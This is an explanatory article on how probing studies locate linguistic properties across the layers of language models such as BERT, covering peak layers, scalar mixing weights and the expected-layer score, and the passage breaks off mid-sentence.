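# How probing studies score the layer at which a language model computes a linguistic property

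## What does it mean to say that a linguistic property sits at a certain layer?

In a probing study, researchers run sentences through a language model, save the vectors (lists of numbers) it produces, and train a small classifier to use them to predict a linguistic property of a word or phrase, such as whether it is a noun. The model builds these vectors in successive layers, so researchers can repeat the process for each layer and report how deep in the model the property appears.

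The best-known result concerns BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that linguistic properties appear across BERT's layers in roughly the order in which older language-processing software worked them out: parts of speech, then constituents (phrases), dependencies (grammatical links between words), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Engineers chose the order in the older software, where each program took the previous program's output as its input, but nobody built such a sequence into BERT. Whether BERT really has this "pipeline order" depends a good deal on what it means for a property to "appear" at a layer.

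### Tokens, layers and residual connections

BERT is an encoder, a model that turns each token in a text into a vector using the words on both sides of it. Tokens are whole words or fragments of words, and Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used a vocabulary of 30,000 of them. Each token starts with a learned vector, to which the model adds information about the token's position. This is layer 0. It doesn't yet include context from the surrounding words, so "bank" has the same word vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. BERT-base has 12 layers above layer 0, with vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24, with vectors of 1,024. Devlin and colleagues trained the model without grammatical labels, on the tasks of guessing randomly chosen tokens, most of them blanked out, from the surrounding text and judging whether one sentence followed another.

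Each layer follows the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and has two steps. In the first step, attention, the layer computes a set of weights for each token over all the tokens in the text, and uses them to add up transformed copies of those tokens' vectors. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights. In the second step, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, so information passes between tokens only during attention.

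Around both steps runs a residual connection, which adds the incoming vector back to the result:

$$\text{output} = \text{LayerNorm}(x + F(x))$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $F$ is the attention or feed-forward step, and LayerNorm rescales the sum to a standard mean and spread. A layer therefore modifies its input vector rather than creating a new one from scratch.

Each attention step usually adds only a small amount of context to a token's vector. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split the output of each attention step into a part from other tokens and a part from the token's own incoming vector, then compared the lengths of the two. Other tokens accounted for 18.8% on average in BERT-base and about 15% in BERT-large. Single cases in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, and the calculation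 leaves out the feed-forward step. These small changes add up over a dozen layers. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found strong mixing of context over the whole stack, but a token's own input usually remained the largest single contributor to its vector. They could still largely recover the original token from the vector, though less well at deeper layers, and they criticised probing studies for ignoring this. A probe that labels "the" as a determiner at layer 9 may only be recognising the word "the", which has been there since layer 0.

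### Probes and the edge-probing tasks

A probe is the small classifier in such an experiment. Researchers freeze the encoder while they train the probe, leaving all the encoder's weights unchanged. Otherwise, as Tenney and colleagues point out in the pipeline paper, training could change the encoder's representations to suit the probing task, and the result would describe the changed model instead of the original.

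Their experiments use edge probing, a format from *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019). Each example is a sentence with one or two marked spans, and the probe receives only the vectors inside those spans. It condenses each span into one vector, feeds the result through a small two-layer network and outputs a separate probability that each possible label applies. Because the spans are already marked, the probe only has to label them. It has no access to the words outside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through the encoder.

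The format covers eight tasks. The last two columns give the scores Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT-large, first with only the layer 0 vectors and then with a learned average of all layers.

| Task | Example | Label | Layer 0 F1 | All layers F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" in "it is a global brand" | noun | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" | verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
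| Dependencies | "Atmosphere" and "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | nominal subject | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Entities | "Disney" | organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" | agent | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | "Disney" and a later "it" | same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles | "pushed" and "Mary" again | aware of the action, among other attributes | 79.6 | 85.8 |
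| Relations | "burst" and "pressure", where pressure caused the burst | cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 |

F1 is a score that punishes both wrong labels and missed ones. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true labels that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

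$TP$ is the number of correct labels the probe gives, $FP$ is the number of incorrect labels it gives, and $FN$ is the number of true labels it misses. If a probe gives 100 labels, 80 of them correct, and the data contain 120 true labels, then precision is 80/100 = 0.80, recall is 80/120 = 0.67, and F1 is 0.73, usually reported as 73 out of 100. The table uses micro-averaged F1, which adds up the counts for all labels before dividing, so common labels affect the score more than rare ones.

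A probe on layer 0, which has no context, already scores 88.1 on parts of speech, because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. The 24 layers add 8.8 points on that task, compared with 18.0 for constituents and 26.2 for relations, so the depth scores for the eight tasks describe improvements of very different sizes. The tasks also use different texts. Five use OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, while dependencies, proto-roles and relations each use another collection.

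### The peak layer

The simplest way to get a depth out of all this is to train a separate probe on each layer and take the layer whose probe does best. If $S(\ell)$ is the score of the probe trained on layer $\ell$ alone, the peak layer is

$$\ell_{\text{peak}} = \arg\max_{\ell} S(\ell)$$

An early example comes from ELMo, a forerunner of BERT with only two layers above its word vectors. Both layers use LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time, and ELMo runs them in both directions. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained a linear classifier to tag parts of speech and got 97.3% accuracy from the first layer and 96.8% from the second. The second layer did better on word sense (which meaning of "play" a sentence uses), with an F1 of 69.0 against 67.4. These gaps are small, and two layers allow only a coarse ordering of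 properties.

*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), by much the same team, used deeper models to test whether the pattern depends on the architecture. It compared a 4-layer LSTM, a 6-layer Transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. Part-of-speech accuracy peaked at layers 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Accuracy on constituents peaked at the same layer or higher, and coreference peaked at the same layer as constituents or higher, near the top of each model. Because this allows ties, it is a weaker claim than a strict sequence. Unlike the other tests, the coreference test used no trained probe. For each pronoun, the researchers picked the earlier noun with the most similar vector, after correcting for local phrase structure and checking that the two agreed in number. At the best layers, this method picked the right noun 52% to 57% of the time, compared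 with 47% for the better of two simple rules.

*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) applied the method to BERT-base, using ten tasks about whole sentences. Instead of marked spans, the probe received a single vector from each layer, the one for the marker that BERT puts at the start of every input.

| Group | What the probe predicts | Layer 1 (%) | Peak (%) | Layer 12 (%) | Peak layer |
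|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 93.9 | 96.2 | 69.5 | 3 |
| Surface | Which words occur | 24.9 | 69.8 | 49.1 | 4 |
| Syntactic | Depth of the syntax tree | 35.9 | 41.3 | 34.7 | 6 |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level constituents | 63.6 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 7 |
| Syntactic | Disturbed word order | 50.3 | 87.0 | 86.4 | 9 |
| Semantic | Tense | 82.2 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 9 |
| Semantic | Number of the subject | 77.6 | 88.1 | 84.0 | 6 |
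| Semantic | Number of the object | 76.7 | 82.2 | 78.7 | 7 |
| Semantic | A randomly replaced noun or verb | 49.9 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 12 |
| Semantic | Swapped clauses | 53.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 | 9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT holds surface information in its lower layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. The surface tasks do peak at lower layers than the others, but the syntactic and semantic tasks overlap. Subject number, classed as a semantic task, peaks at the same layer as tree depth, a syntactic one. Disturbed word order, also a syntactic task, peaks later than object number, a semantic one. Subject number is also arguably as much a matter of grammar as of meaning.

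Reporting only the peak layer also leaves out the shape of the curve. Tense peaks at layer 9, but every layer from 5 to 12 scores within half a point of that peak. Results can also differ between easy and hard examples of the same phenomenon. In a further experiment, Jawahar and colleagues had a probe predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. Moving from layer 7 to layer 8 raised the probe's score by 0.2 points when no misleading noun stood between subject and verb, and by 5.7 points when two did.

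Tenney and colleagues objected to single-layer probes for a different reason. They argued that information about a span may be spread across several layers, and that upper layers may discard some of it. They replaced the peak layer with two scores, one computed from learned weights over all the layers and the other from the gain from adding each layer.

### Four readings of "found at layer 7"

If someone reports from the table above that BERT has top-level constituents at layer 7, the safest interpretation is that they are *easiest to read* there. A peak layer is only the layer where a probe of this type, on this data, scores highest.

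The report could also mean that the constituents *first become readable* at layer 7, and this would be wrong. The probe's accuracy is 71.3% at layer 4 and 81.3% at layer 5. To speak of a first layer at all one needs a threshold $t$:

$$\ell_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : S(\ell) \ge t\}$$

With $t$ at 80% the answer is layer 5, and with $t$ at 70% it is layer 2. Residual connections are one reason a first layer and a peak can be far apart. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how information that one layer adds stays in the running sum unless a later layer deletes it. This analysis applies only approximately to BERT, because it covers models that process text from left to right and leaves out normalisation, whereas BERT rescales the sum after every step. Still, much of what a probe detects at layer 7 may be left over from layer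 5 or below.

On a third reading, BERT *uses* the constituents at layer 7, meaning that its later layers, and ultimately its predictions of missing words, depend on them. No probe score can establish this, because the researchers train the probe separately and no part of BERT has to perform the same calculation. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". To find out, one would have to remove the information about constituents from the vectors at layer 7 and check whether BERT's predictions change.

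The fourth reading is that BERT *computes* the constituents at layer 7, meaning that this layer's attention and feed-forward steps work out something the lower layers had not. This is probably what most people have in mind when they hear that a property "sits" at a layer, but a rise in the probe's score is poor evidence for it. For example, accuracy at identifying which words occur in a sentence climbs from 24.9% at layer 1 to 69.8% at layer 4, even though the words are the input and there is nothing to compute. The score rises because the start marker has the same vector at layer 0 in every sentence, and attention needs a few layers to bring information about the words to it. The ten-point jump for constituents between layers 4 and 5 could have the same cause, if lower layers had already worked out the structure at the nouns and verbs and layer 5 merely copied it to the marker. Edge probing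 helps by taking its vectors from the words in question, but attention moves information between those words too.

The pipeline order is a much stronger claim on some of these readings than on others. If it means that properties become readable, or easiest to read, in a certain sequence, then probe scores are at least the right kind of evidence. For the comparison with the old software to hold, BERT would also have to compute constituents and then use them to compute semantic roles, because in that software the parser's output went into the program that assigned roles. The word "rediscovers" in the pipeline paper's title suggests this stronger reading, though the paper claims the order only on average. It also gives an example of the reverse order, a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs". The probes first label Toronto as a place, and switch to an organisation,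 the team, only after the semantic role has become clear.

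## How do scalar mixing weights score depth, and what distorts them?

Tenney and colleagues trained a single probe on a blend of all the layers, rather than probing each layer separately. They trained the proportions of the blend along with the probe, then used the resulting values to score how deep each property lies.

### The scalar mix and the centre of gravity

The blend comes from ELMo, and its proportions are called scalar mixing weights. For token $i$, the probe receives the vector

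$$\mathbf{h}_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} e^{a_k}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the token's vector at layer $\ell$. Each layer has one trainable number $a_\ell$. The formula on the right, a softmax, turns these numbers into positive weights $s_\ell$ that sum to one. With three layers and $a$ = 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The scale factor $\gamma$ lengthens or shortens the whole blend.

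For BERT-large, this adds only 26 parameters to the probe (one weight for each of the 25 layers, counting layer 0, plus $\gamma$), and each task has its own set. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the probe to reduce the same error.

The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s_\ell$$

In the three-layer example it is 0.24 + 2 × 0.67 = 1.58. Very different weights can share a centre. In a 24-layer model, putting everything on layer 12 gives a centre of 12, and so does splitting the weight between layers 0 and 24 or weighting all layers equally. Tenney and colleagues therefore also report how far the weights are from equal, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution:

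$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell \log\frac{s_\ell}{1/(L+1)} = \log(L+1) - H(s)$$

$H(s)$ is the entropy of the weights. When all the weights are equal, $H(s)$ is highest and $K$ is zero. If one layer of BERT-large has all the weight, $K$ reaches its maximum of log 25, or 3.22 with natural logarithms. Five layers with a fifth of the weight each give a $K$ of log 5, or 1.61, whether they are neighbours or far apart, because $K$ ignores the order of the layers.

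Tenney and colleagues treat a higher weight as evidence that a layer contains more information about the task. But the weights come entirely from the training data, so de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) warned in *What's so special about BERT's layers?* that the weights don't indicate how important a layer is for unseen text.

### The results for BERT-large

The table gives the centres of gravity that Tenney and colleagues found for the eight edge-probing tasks. The last column compares each one with 12, the centre of gravity when all the weights are equal.

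| Task | Centre of gravity | Distance from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 11.68 | −0.32 |
| Constituents | 13.06 | +1.06 |
| Dependencies | 13.75 | +1.75 |
| Entities | 13.16 | +1.16 |
| Semantic roles | 13.63 | +1.63 |
| Coreference | 15.80 | +3.80 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 12.72 | +0.72 |
| Relations | 12.83 | +0.83 |

Part of speech comes lowest and coreference highest, as in the pipeline order, with about four layers between them. The other six tasks fall within about one layer of each other. Dependencies come 0.12 layers above semantic roles, which reverses one step of the pipeline, but the gap is too small to mean much. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) calculated a correlation of only 0.32 between these centres and the pipeline order across all eight tasks.

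The weights behind the centres are mostly largest at layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues found that the weights for syntactic tasks tend to be concentrated on a few layers, whereas those for proto-roles and relations are close to uniform. In BERT-base, the tasks followed the same general order at similar relative depths. In ELMo, the first LSTM layer had the highest weight on every task, so the most heavily weighted layer did not distinguish the properties.

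### Layers with short vectors need large weights

A layer's contribution to the blend depends on the length of its vectors (their norm) as well as on its weight. Suppose a probe mixes only layers 1 and 2, and works best when both contribute equally. If their vectors have the same norm, each layer gets a weight of 1/2 and the centre is 1.5. If the norms are 1 and 10, equal contributions require

$$s_1 \cdot 1 = s_2 \cdot 10, \qquad s_1 + s_2 = 1$$

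which gives $s_1 = 10/11$ and $s_2 = 1/11$. The centre falls to 10/11 + 2/11 = 1.09. Nothing has happened to the information in either layer, and since $\gamma$ can correct the overall length, the probe can make exactly the same predictions as before. The property has moved down by 0.41 layers because of a change of units.

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, showed that this is a practical problem for XLNet, a relative of BERT trained to predict a text's tokens in shuffled orders. They measured the vector norms of 500 sampled tokens at every layer of the base-size models and averaged three such runs. XLNet's layer 0 vectors were far shorter than those of its other layers, while BERT's norms stayed about the same across layers.

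This offers an explanation for a puzzling earlier result. In *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained coreference probes on XLNet-large and remarked that, "oddly enough", the largest weight fell on layer 0 with two of their methods for condensing a span into one vector. Coreference depends heavily on context and layer 0 has none, so it would be strange if that layer represented coreference best. Fayyaz and colleagues argued that the large weight merely compensates for layer 0's short vectors. Their explanation is much more plausible, although they measured XLNet-base rather than XLNet-large and presented the earlier remark as a firmer conclusion about XLNet than it was.

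They suggest normalising the vectors just before mixing, so that every layer is on the same scale. In the two-layer example, this restores the centre to 1.5. Peters and colleagues had already mentioned in the ELMo paper that normalising each layer before weighting sometimes helped. *BERMo* (2021), which builds ELMo's mix into BERT, also normalises the layers first. Fayyaz and colleagues reported normalised weights in an appendix, but for their main comparison of models they probed each layer separately and scored it by description length instead of using mixing weights.

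The objection is weaker for BERT, whose vector norms vary little, probably because it rescales its vectors at the end of every layer. But Fayyaz and colleagues warned that even minor differences in norm might affect the conclusions. As a rough estimate, if the vectors in layers 13 to 24 were 10% longer than those below, equal contributions from all layers would put the centre at 11.7 instead of 12. This shift of 0.3 layers is larger than the gap between dependencies and semantic roles but small compared with the four layers between part of speech and coreference.

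The eight tasks also share the same encoder, so a difference in norms will tend to shift all their centres in the same direction. It could still change the order of two tasks if one has its weight in the middle layers and the other has it at both ends. Fayyaz and colleagues mainly criticised comparisons between models, where the encoders differ and the centres may not shift in the same direction.

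### Neighbouring layers can trade weight

Because of the residual connections, each layer's vectors contain much of what was in the layer below. If layers 14 and 15 were identical and had a combined weight of 0.4, the probe would make the same predictions however that weight was divided between them, but the centre could differ by up to 0.4 layers. If six identical layers in a row had all the weight, the centre could lie anywhere in a range of five layers. Real layers are never identical, so the training data will favour some weightings, but perhaps only slightly.

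The centre may be more stable than the individual weights. Suppose that a token's vector changes by the same amount $\mathbf{v}$ at every layer, so that $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{u} + \ell\,\mathbf{v}$. Then

$$\sum_{\ell} s_\ell\,(\mathbf{u} + \ell\,\mathbf{v}) = \mathbf{u} + \bar{E}_s\,\mathbf{v}$$

and the blend depends on the weights only through their centre of gravity. Moving some weight from layer 10 to layers 9 and 11 in equal parts would change neither the blend nor the centre. BERT's vectors don't move in a straight line through 24 layers, but if they do so roughly over a few layers at a time, the centre is a better summary than a list of weights.

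Even so, a probe may do almost as well with a quite different centre. Toshniwal and colleagues compared learned weights with a plain average of all layers on coreference, using six ways of condensing a span. For BERT-large, the plain average lowered F1 by 0.3 points on average, with changes for individual methods ranging from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.1. A plain average has a centre of 12 by construction, whereas the learned centre for coreference in the pipeline paper is 15.80, the furthest from 12 of any task there. One likely reason equal weights did nearly as well is that the rest of the probe comes after the blend and can amplify its useful parts. For XLNet-large, the plain average lowered F1 by 0.1 points on average, although some of the learned weights were sharply peaked.

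The weights are more than noise, though. De Vries and colleagues plotted them for a Dutch and a multilingual BERT and found mostly smooth curves over depth, even though the probe has no information about which layers are next to each other. They took this as a sign that the weights respond to gradual changes in the vectors. That seems right, but we would also expect smooth curves if neighbouring layers were nearly interchangeable. Two layers with almost the same vectors receive almost the same adjustments in training, so their weights stay close whether or not the difference between them matters to the task.

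Repeating the training with different random starting values is a more direct check. Niu and colleagues did this with their own probe, which computes separate layer weights for each sentence. When the probe was trained to detect disturbed word order using BERT-base, the standard deviation of the most heavily weighted layer across sentences was 2.16 layers in one run and 0.78 in another. The first run also had a cluster of sentences at layer 12 that was missing from the second. Tenney and colleagues' weights are probably steadier, since the same weights have to fit the whole training set.

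### Weights that hardly move point to the middle

Training usually starts with every $a_\ell$ at zero, which gives each of BERT-large's layers a weight of 0.04 and puts the centre at 12. If training barely changes the weights, the property appears to be in the middle of the model, whatever the layers contain.

The weights can be slow to move. If $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the gradient of the probe's error with respect to the blended vector of token $i$ (the direction in which a change to that vector would increase the error fastest), then the gradient for one layer's scalar is

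$$\frac{\partial\,\text{error}}{\partial a_\ell} = \gamma\, s_\ell \sum_i \mathbf{g}_i \cdot \Big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} - \sum_k s_k \mathbf{h}_i^{(k)}\Big)$$

The bracket contains the difference between the layer's vector and the current average of all layers. If the layers are similar, this difference is small, and so is the gradient for the weight. The factor $s_\ell$, initially 0.04, shrinks the gradient further.

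The optimiser also limits how quickly the mixing weights can change. Edge-probing studies commonly use Adam, which changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, however large the gradient. Toshniwal and colleagues report that the original edge-probing work used a learning rate of 0.0001, and found that a rate five times higher noticeably improved their own results. For one layer to reach three times the weight of another, their scalars must differ by log 3, or about 1.1. Even if one scalar rises and the other falls at every step, that takes about 5,500 steps at the lower rate.

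A small dataset may not provide enough training for the weights to move far from their starting values. The relations task has 6,851 training examples, compared with nearly 600,000 for semantic roles. Tenney and colleagues suggested that the weights on relations and proto-roles are nearly uniform either because BERT may have trouble representing these properties or because semantic information may be inherently harder to localise. For relations at least, a third possibility is that training stopped before the weights had moved far. $K$ shows that the weights are close to uniform, but it can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

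Weights that have moved only part of the way also distort the score. Tenney and colleagues describe the entity weights as weakly concentrated in high layers, yet their centre is 13.16, just above the middle. A mixture of 80% uniform weights and 20% weights centred on layer 18 would have almost the same centre:

$$0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 18 = 13.2$$

A centre near 13 can come from a strong preference for layer 13 or a weak preference for much higher layers. Regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values, can have the same effect by pulling the scalars towards zero. The ELMo paper notes that a strong penalty reduces the mix to a simple average of the layers.

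### Learned weights and layer quality in speech models

Speech researchers use the same mix with models that turn audio into layers of vectors, and they have compared the weights more directly with how well single layers perform. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) reports an extreme case of the norm problem. In the large versions of three models, the last layer had very small values and an extremely large weight, but in one of them, wav2vec 2.0, that layer held no useful information when tested alone.

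The same study then normalised every layer before mixing and compared the new weights with the scores of separate probes on the odd-numbered layers of two models. The rank correlation was 0.71 for removing noise from speech, 0.49 for identifying the speaker, 0.39 for recognising phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and 0.37 for recognising emotion. For converting one voice into another it was −0.69, meaning that layers with higher weights tended to score worse when probed alone. For speaker identification, the layer with the highest weight was not the best-scoring layer in either model. Normalisation therefore removes one distortion, but the weights still do not rank layers reliably.

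The study concludes that layer weights are "not informative", which is too strong for the tasks with correlations of 0.49 and 0.71. Single-layer scores are also an imperfect standard for judging the weights, because a layer that does poorly alone can add useful information to a blend, and a good layer can get a low weight when its neighbour supplies the same information. But testing the layers one by one, as the study advises, is still the better way to find the best layer for a task.

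Later work is just as mixed. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Audio Deepfake Detection via Layer Selection and Fusion* (2025), the weights seemed consistent with the best single layer for four speech models but not for two others, where high layers received substantial weight. *CAL-MOS* (2026), which predicts how listeners will rate speech quality, found that simple weighted mixing could not reliably replace careful layer selection. Some researchers still use the weights to locate information. *TS-SUPERB* (2025), for example, takes a peak at layer 10 as a sign that a model encodes meaning in its top layers.

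Weights can be consistent and still make little difference to performance. *From Spectrograms to Shallow Speech SSL* (2026) describes a detector of fake videos that mixes six speech layers, with weights computed separately for each video. Over three training runs, the first layer's weight averaged 0.36 and the sixth's 0.08. The first layer had the largest weight for at least 88% of test videos in every run. Yet replacing the learned weights in one trained detector with equal ones, without any retraining, lowered its score by only 1.34 points, from about 89.6.

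The weights also depend on the probe's task. In *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a system trained to reconstruct clean audio put most of its weight on layer 0, although information about phonemes peaked in the upper layers. In *Improving Large Audio-Language Model Embedding Baselines for Instruction-Aware Speech Retrieval*, Li, Chiang and Lee (2026) ran searches with each layer separately and found that a search for the same speaker calls for different layers than a search for an answer. They therefore compute new weights from each user's instructions.

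## How is the expected layer calculated, and what does it measure?

Tenney and colleagues used cumulative scoring to measure how well a probe does with only the lower part of the model. Mixing weights can't provide this measurement because they describe one probe that can draw on every layer. For cumulative scoring, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how the score rose along the series. They then reduced each task's scores to a single depth, the expected layer.

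### Twenty-five probes for each task

For BERT-large, the first probe uses only layer 0. The second uses a learned mix of layers 0 and 1, the third a mix of layers 0 to 2, and so on up to a twenty-fifth probe that mixes all the layers. The weights of this last probe gave the centres of gravity. Each probe learns its own scale factor and mixing weights. The mix is always the same length as a single layer's vector, so the last probe has only 24 more parameters than the first. Any improvement almost certainly comes from the extra layers rather than from a bigger classifier.

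Tenney and colleagues objected to the simpler method of probing each layer separately, partly because such probes miss whatever the upper layers have discarded. Such losses appear in BERT-base. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019) reports seven sets of results for linear probes on pairs of words, with one probe per layer. In six of them, the score peaked at layer 8 or 9, then fell by 1.1 to 4.0 points by layer 12. For example, probes that labeled the link between two words in a graph of the sentence's meaning scored 80.4 at layer 0, 93.2 at layer 8 and 90.1 at layer 12. A cumulative probe that has reached layer 12 can still use layer 8, so it shouldn't suffer this loss.

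*What's so special about BERT's layers?* compared single-layer and cumulative probes on a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. Some layers scored lower than the layer below when probed alone, but raised the cumulative score when added to the mix of layers. De Vries and colleagues inferred that the models lose some information to make room for new information. A single-layer probe measures only the net effect of the loss and the gain, while a cumulative probe can still use the lost information from lower layers.

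Adding a layer sometimes lowers a cumulative probe's score, even though the probe could avoid this by giving the new layer a weight close to zero. Tenney and colleagues saw drops in the last one or two layers of BERT-large, and de Vries and colleagues saw them in the later layers of their models. Both attributed the drops to overfitting, in which the probe learns accidental patterns in its training examples. Slow training of the weights could also contribute. If every layer starts with an equal weight, a useless new layer takes weight away from the useful ones until training reduces its share.

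### From gains to an average layer

Let $S(\ell)$ now stand for the score of the cumulative probe that has reached layer $\ell$. The differential score is the gain from the newest layer:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)$$

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

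The expected layer has the same form as the centre of gravity, but its weights are changes in performance on held-out examples. This avoids the objection that mixing weights reflect only the training examples.

Tenney and colleagues call the result a pseudo-expectation because F1, unlike accuracy, is not an average over examples. Suppose a probe is scored by accuracy instead. It labels 88 of 100 words correctly with layer 0, 93 when layer 1 is added and 96 when layer 2 is added, and it never loses a word it has labeled correctly. Five words therefore become correct at layer 1 and three at layer 2, so the expected layer is (5 × 1 + 3 × 2)/8 = 1.38. This is the average layer at which context from BERT first lets the probe label these eight words correctly.

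Each additional correct label doesn't always raise F1 by the same amount. If a probe gives 100 labels, 80 of them correct, and there are 120 true labels, adding one more correct label raises F1 by 0.58 points. If only 20 of the 100 were correct, adding one would raise F1 by 0.82 points. A one-point gain in F1 at layer 1 may therefore represent a different number of labels from a one-point gain at layer 10.

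Even with accuracy, the gains would be net. If layer 2 corrects ten words and spoils seven, the differential score shows a gain of three. Tenney and colleagues' poster shows individual labels changing across layers in a sentence that begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "China Today" is the name of a broadcaster. The part-of-speech probes switch from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5. The entity probes switch from a date to an organisation in layers 4 to 5, and the semantic-role probes begin to label the name as the agent in layers 6 to 9. These corrections come in pipeline order, unlike those in the "smoked Toronto" sentence, but in both sentences a probe produced a wrong label well before the right one.

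The sums start at layer 1, so the score at layer 0 is not counted as a gain. Tenney and colleagues wanted to describe the layers that use context, and the layer 0 probe can only resolve what they call "trivial" examples, which can be labeled from the words alone. For part of speech, the layer 0 probe scores 88.5, and the full probe, which mixes all the layers, scores 96.7. If those 88.5 points counted as a gain at layer 0, the expected layer would drop from 3.39 to 0.29 and would mostly measure how predictable the labels are without context. The formula also leaves out the gap between the full probe's score and 100, since no layer has resolved those cases.

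### An equivalent formula

The denominator is easy to simplify. Each score except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves the total gain, $S(L) - S(0)$. In the numerator, $S(\ell)$ appears $\ell$ times with a plus sign and $\ell + 1$ times with a minus sign, so one negative copy remains for every layer below the top:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,[S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)] = L\,S(L) - \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} S(\ell)$$

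Subtracting $S(0)$ from every score doesn't change the right-hand side, because it removes $L$ copies of $S(0)$ from each of the two terms. Dividing by the total gain then gives

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = L - \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \frac{S(\ell) - S(0)}{S(L) - S(0)}$$

Each fraction is the share of the total gain that the probe has made by layer $\ell$. The earlier the curve rises, the larger these shares are and the lower the expected layer. The layer where the curve peaks has no special role in the formula.

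If the scores never fall from one layer to the next, the expected layer is also the average, over all thresholds $t$ between $S(0)$ and $S(L)$, of the first layer whose score reaches $t$. This is because, when $t$ is chosen uniformly at random from that range, the chance that layer $\ell$ is the first to reach it is the layer's gain divided by the total gain, which is its weight in the expected layer. The expected layer is therefore closer to "first becomes readable" than to the other possible meanings of "found at layer 7".

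If the whole gain in score comes at layer 1, the expected layer is 1, the lowest possible value when the score never falls from one layer to the next. If every layer adds the same amount, the expected layer is $(L+1)/2$, or 12.5 for BERT-large.

### Two tasks that change places

Here are two invented tasks for a model with four layers above layer 0.

| Task | $S(0)$ | $S(1)$ | $S(2)$ | $S(3)$ | $S(4)$ | Expected layer | Highest score at |
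|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.29 | layer 3 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.18 | layer 4 |

For task A, the gains are 0.15, 0.05, 0.02 and −0.01, and they sum to 0.21:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{1(0.15) + 2(0.05) + 3(0.02) + 4(-0.01)}{0.21} = \frac{0.27}{0.21} = 1.29$$

For task B, they are 0.34, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{1(0.34) + 2(0.02) + 3(0.01) + 4(0.01)}{0.38} = \frac{0.45}{0.38} = 1.18$$

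The equivalent formula gives the same results: 4 − 0.57/0.21 for A and 4 − 1.07/0.38 for B.

The layer with the highest score is earlier for A than for B, but the expected layer is lower for B, because B makes 89% of its gain at layer 1 and A makes only 71%. Yet the probe for A scores higher than the probe for B at every layer. With a fixed threshold of 0.85, A would appear at layer 1 and B at layer 2. B has the lower expected layer only because the formula measures each task against its own starting point and total gain. A fixed threshold is therefore better for finding when a property becomes reliable enough to use, while the expected layer is better for finding where context improves the score most.

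### Small gains and late drops

The total gain is in the denominator, so a small change in the final score can change the expected layer a lot. If task A's scores at layers 0 to 3 stayed the same but its final score were 0.93 instead of 0.91, its expected layer would be 1.52. With a final score of 0.89 it would be 1.00, and with 0.84 it would be −0.07, which is below layer 0. When the score drops at the last layer, that layer gets a negative weight, which lowers the average.

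In general, if the final score rises by $\varepsilon$ and nothing else changes, the expected layer rises by

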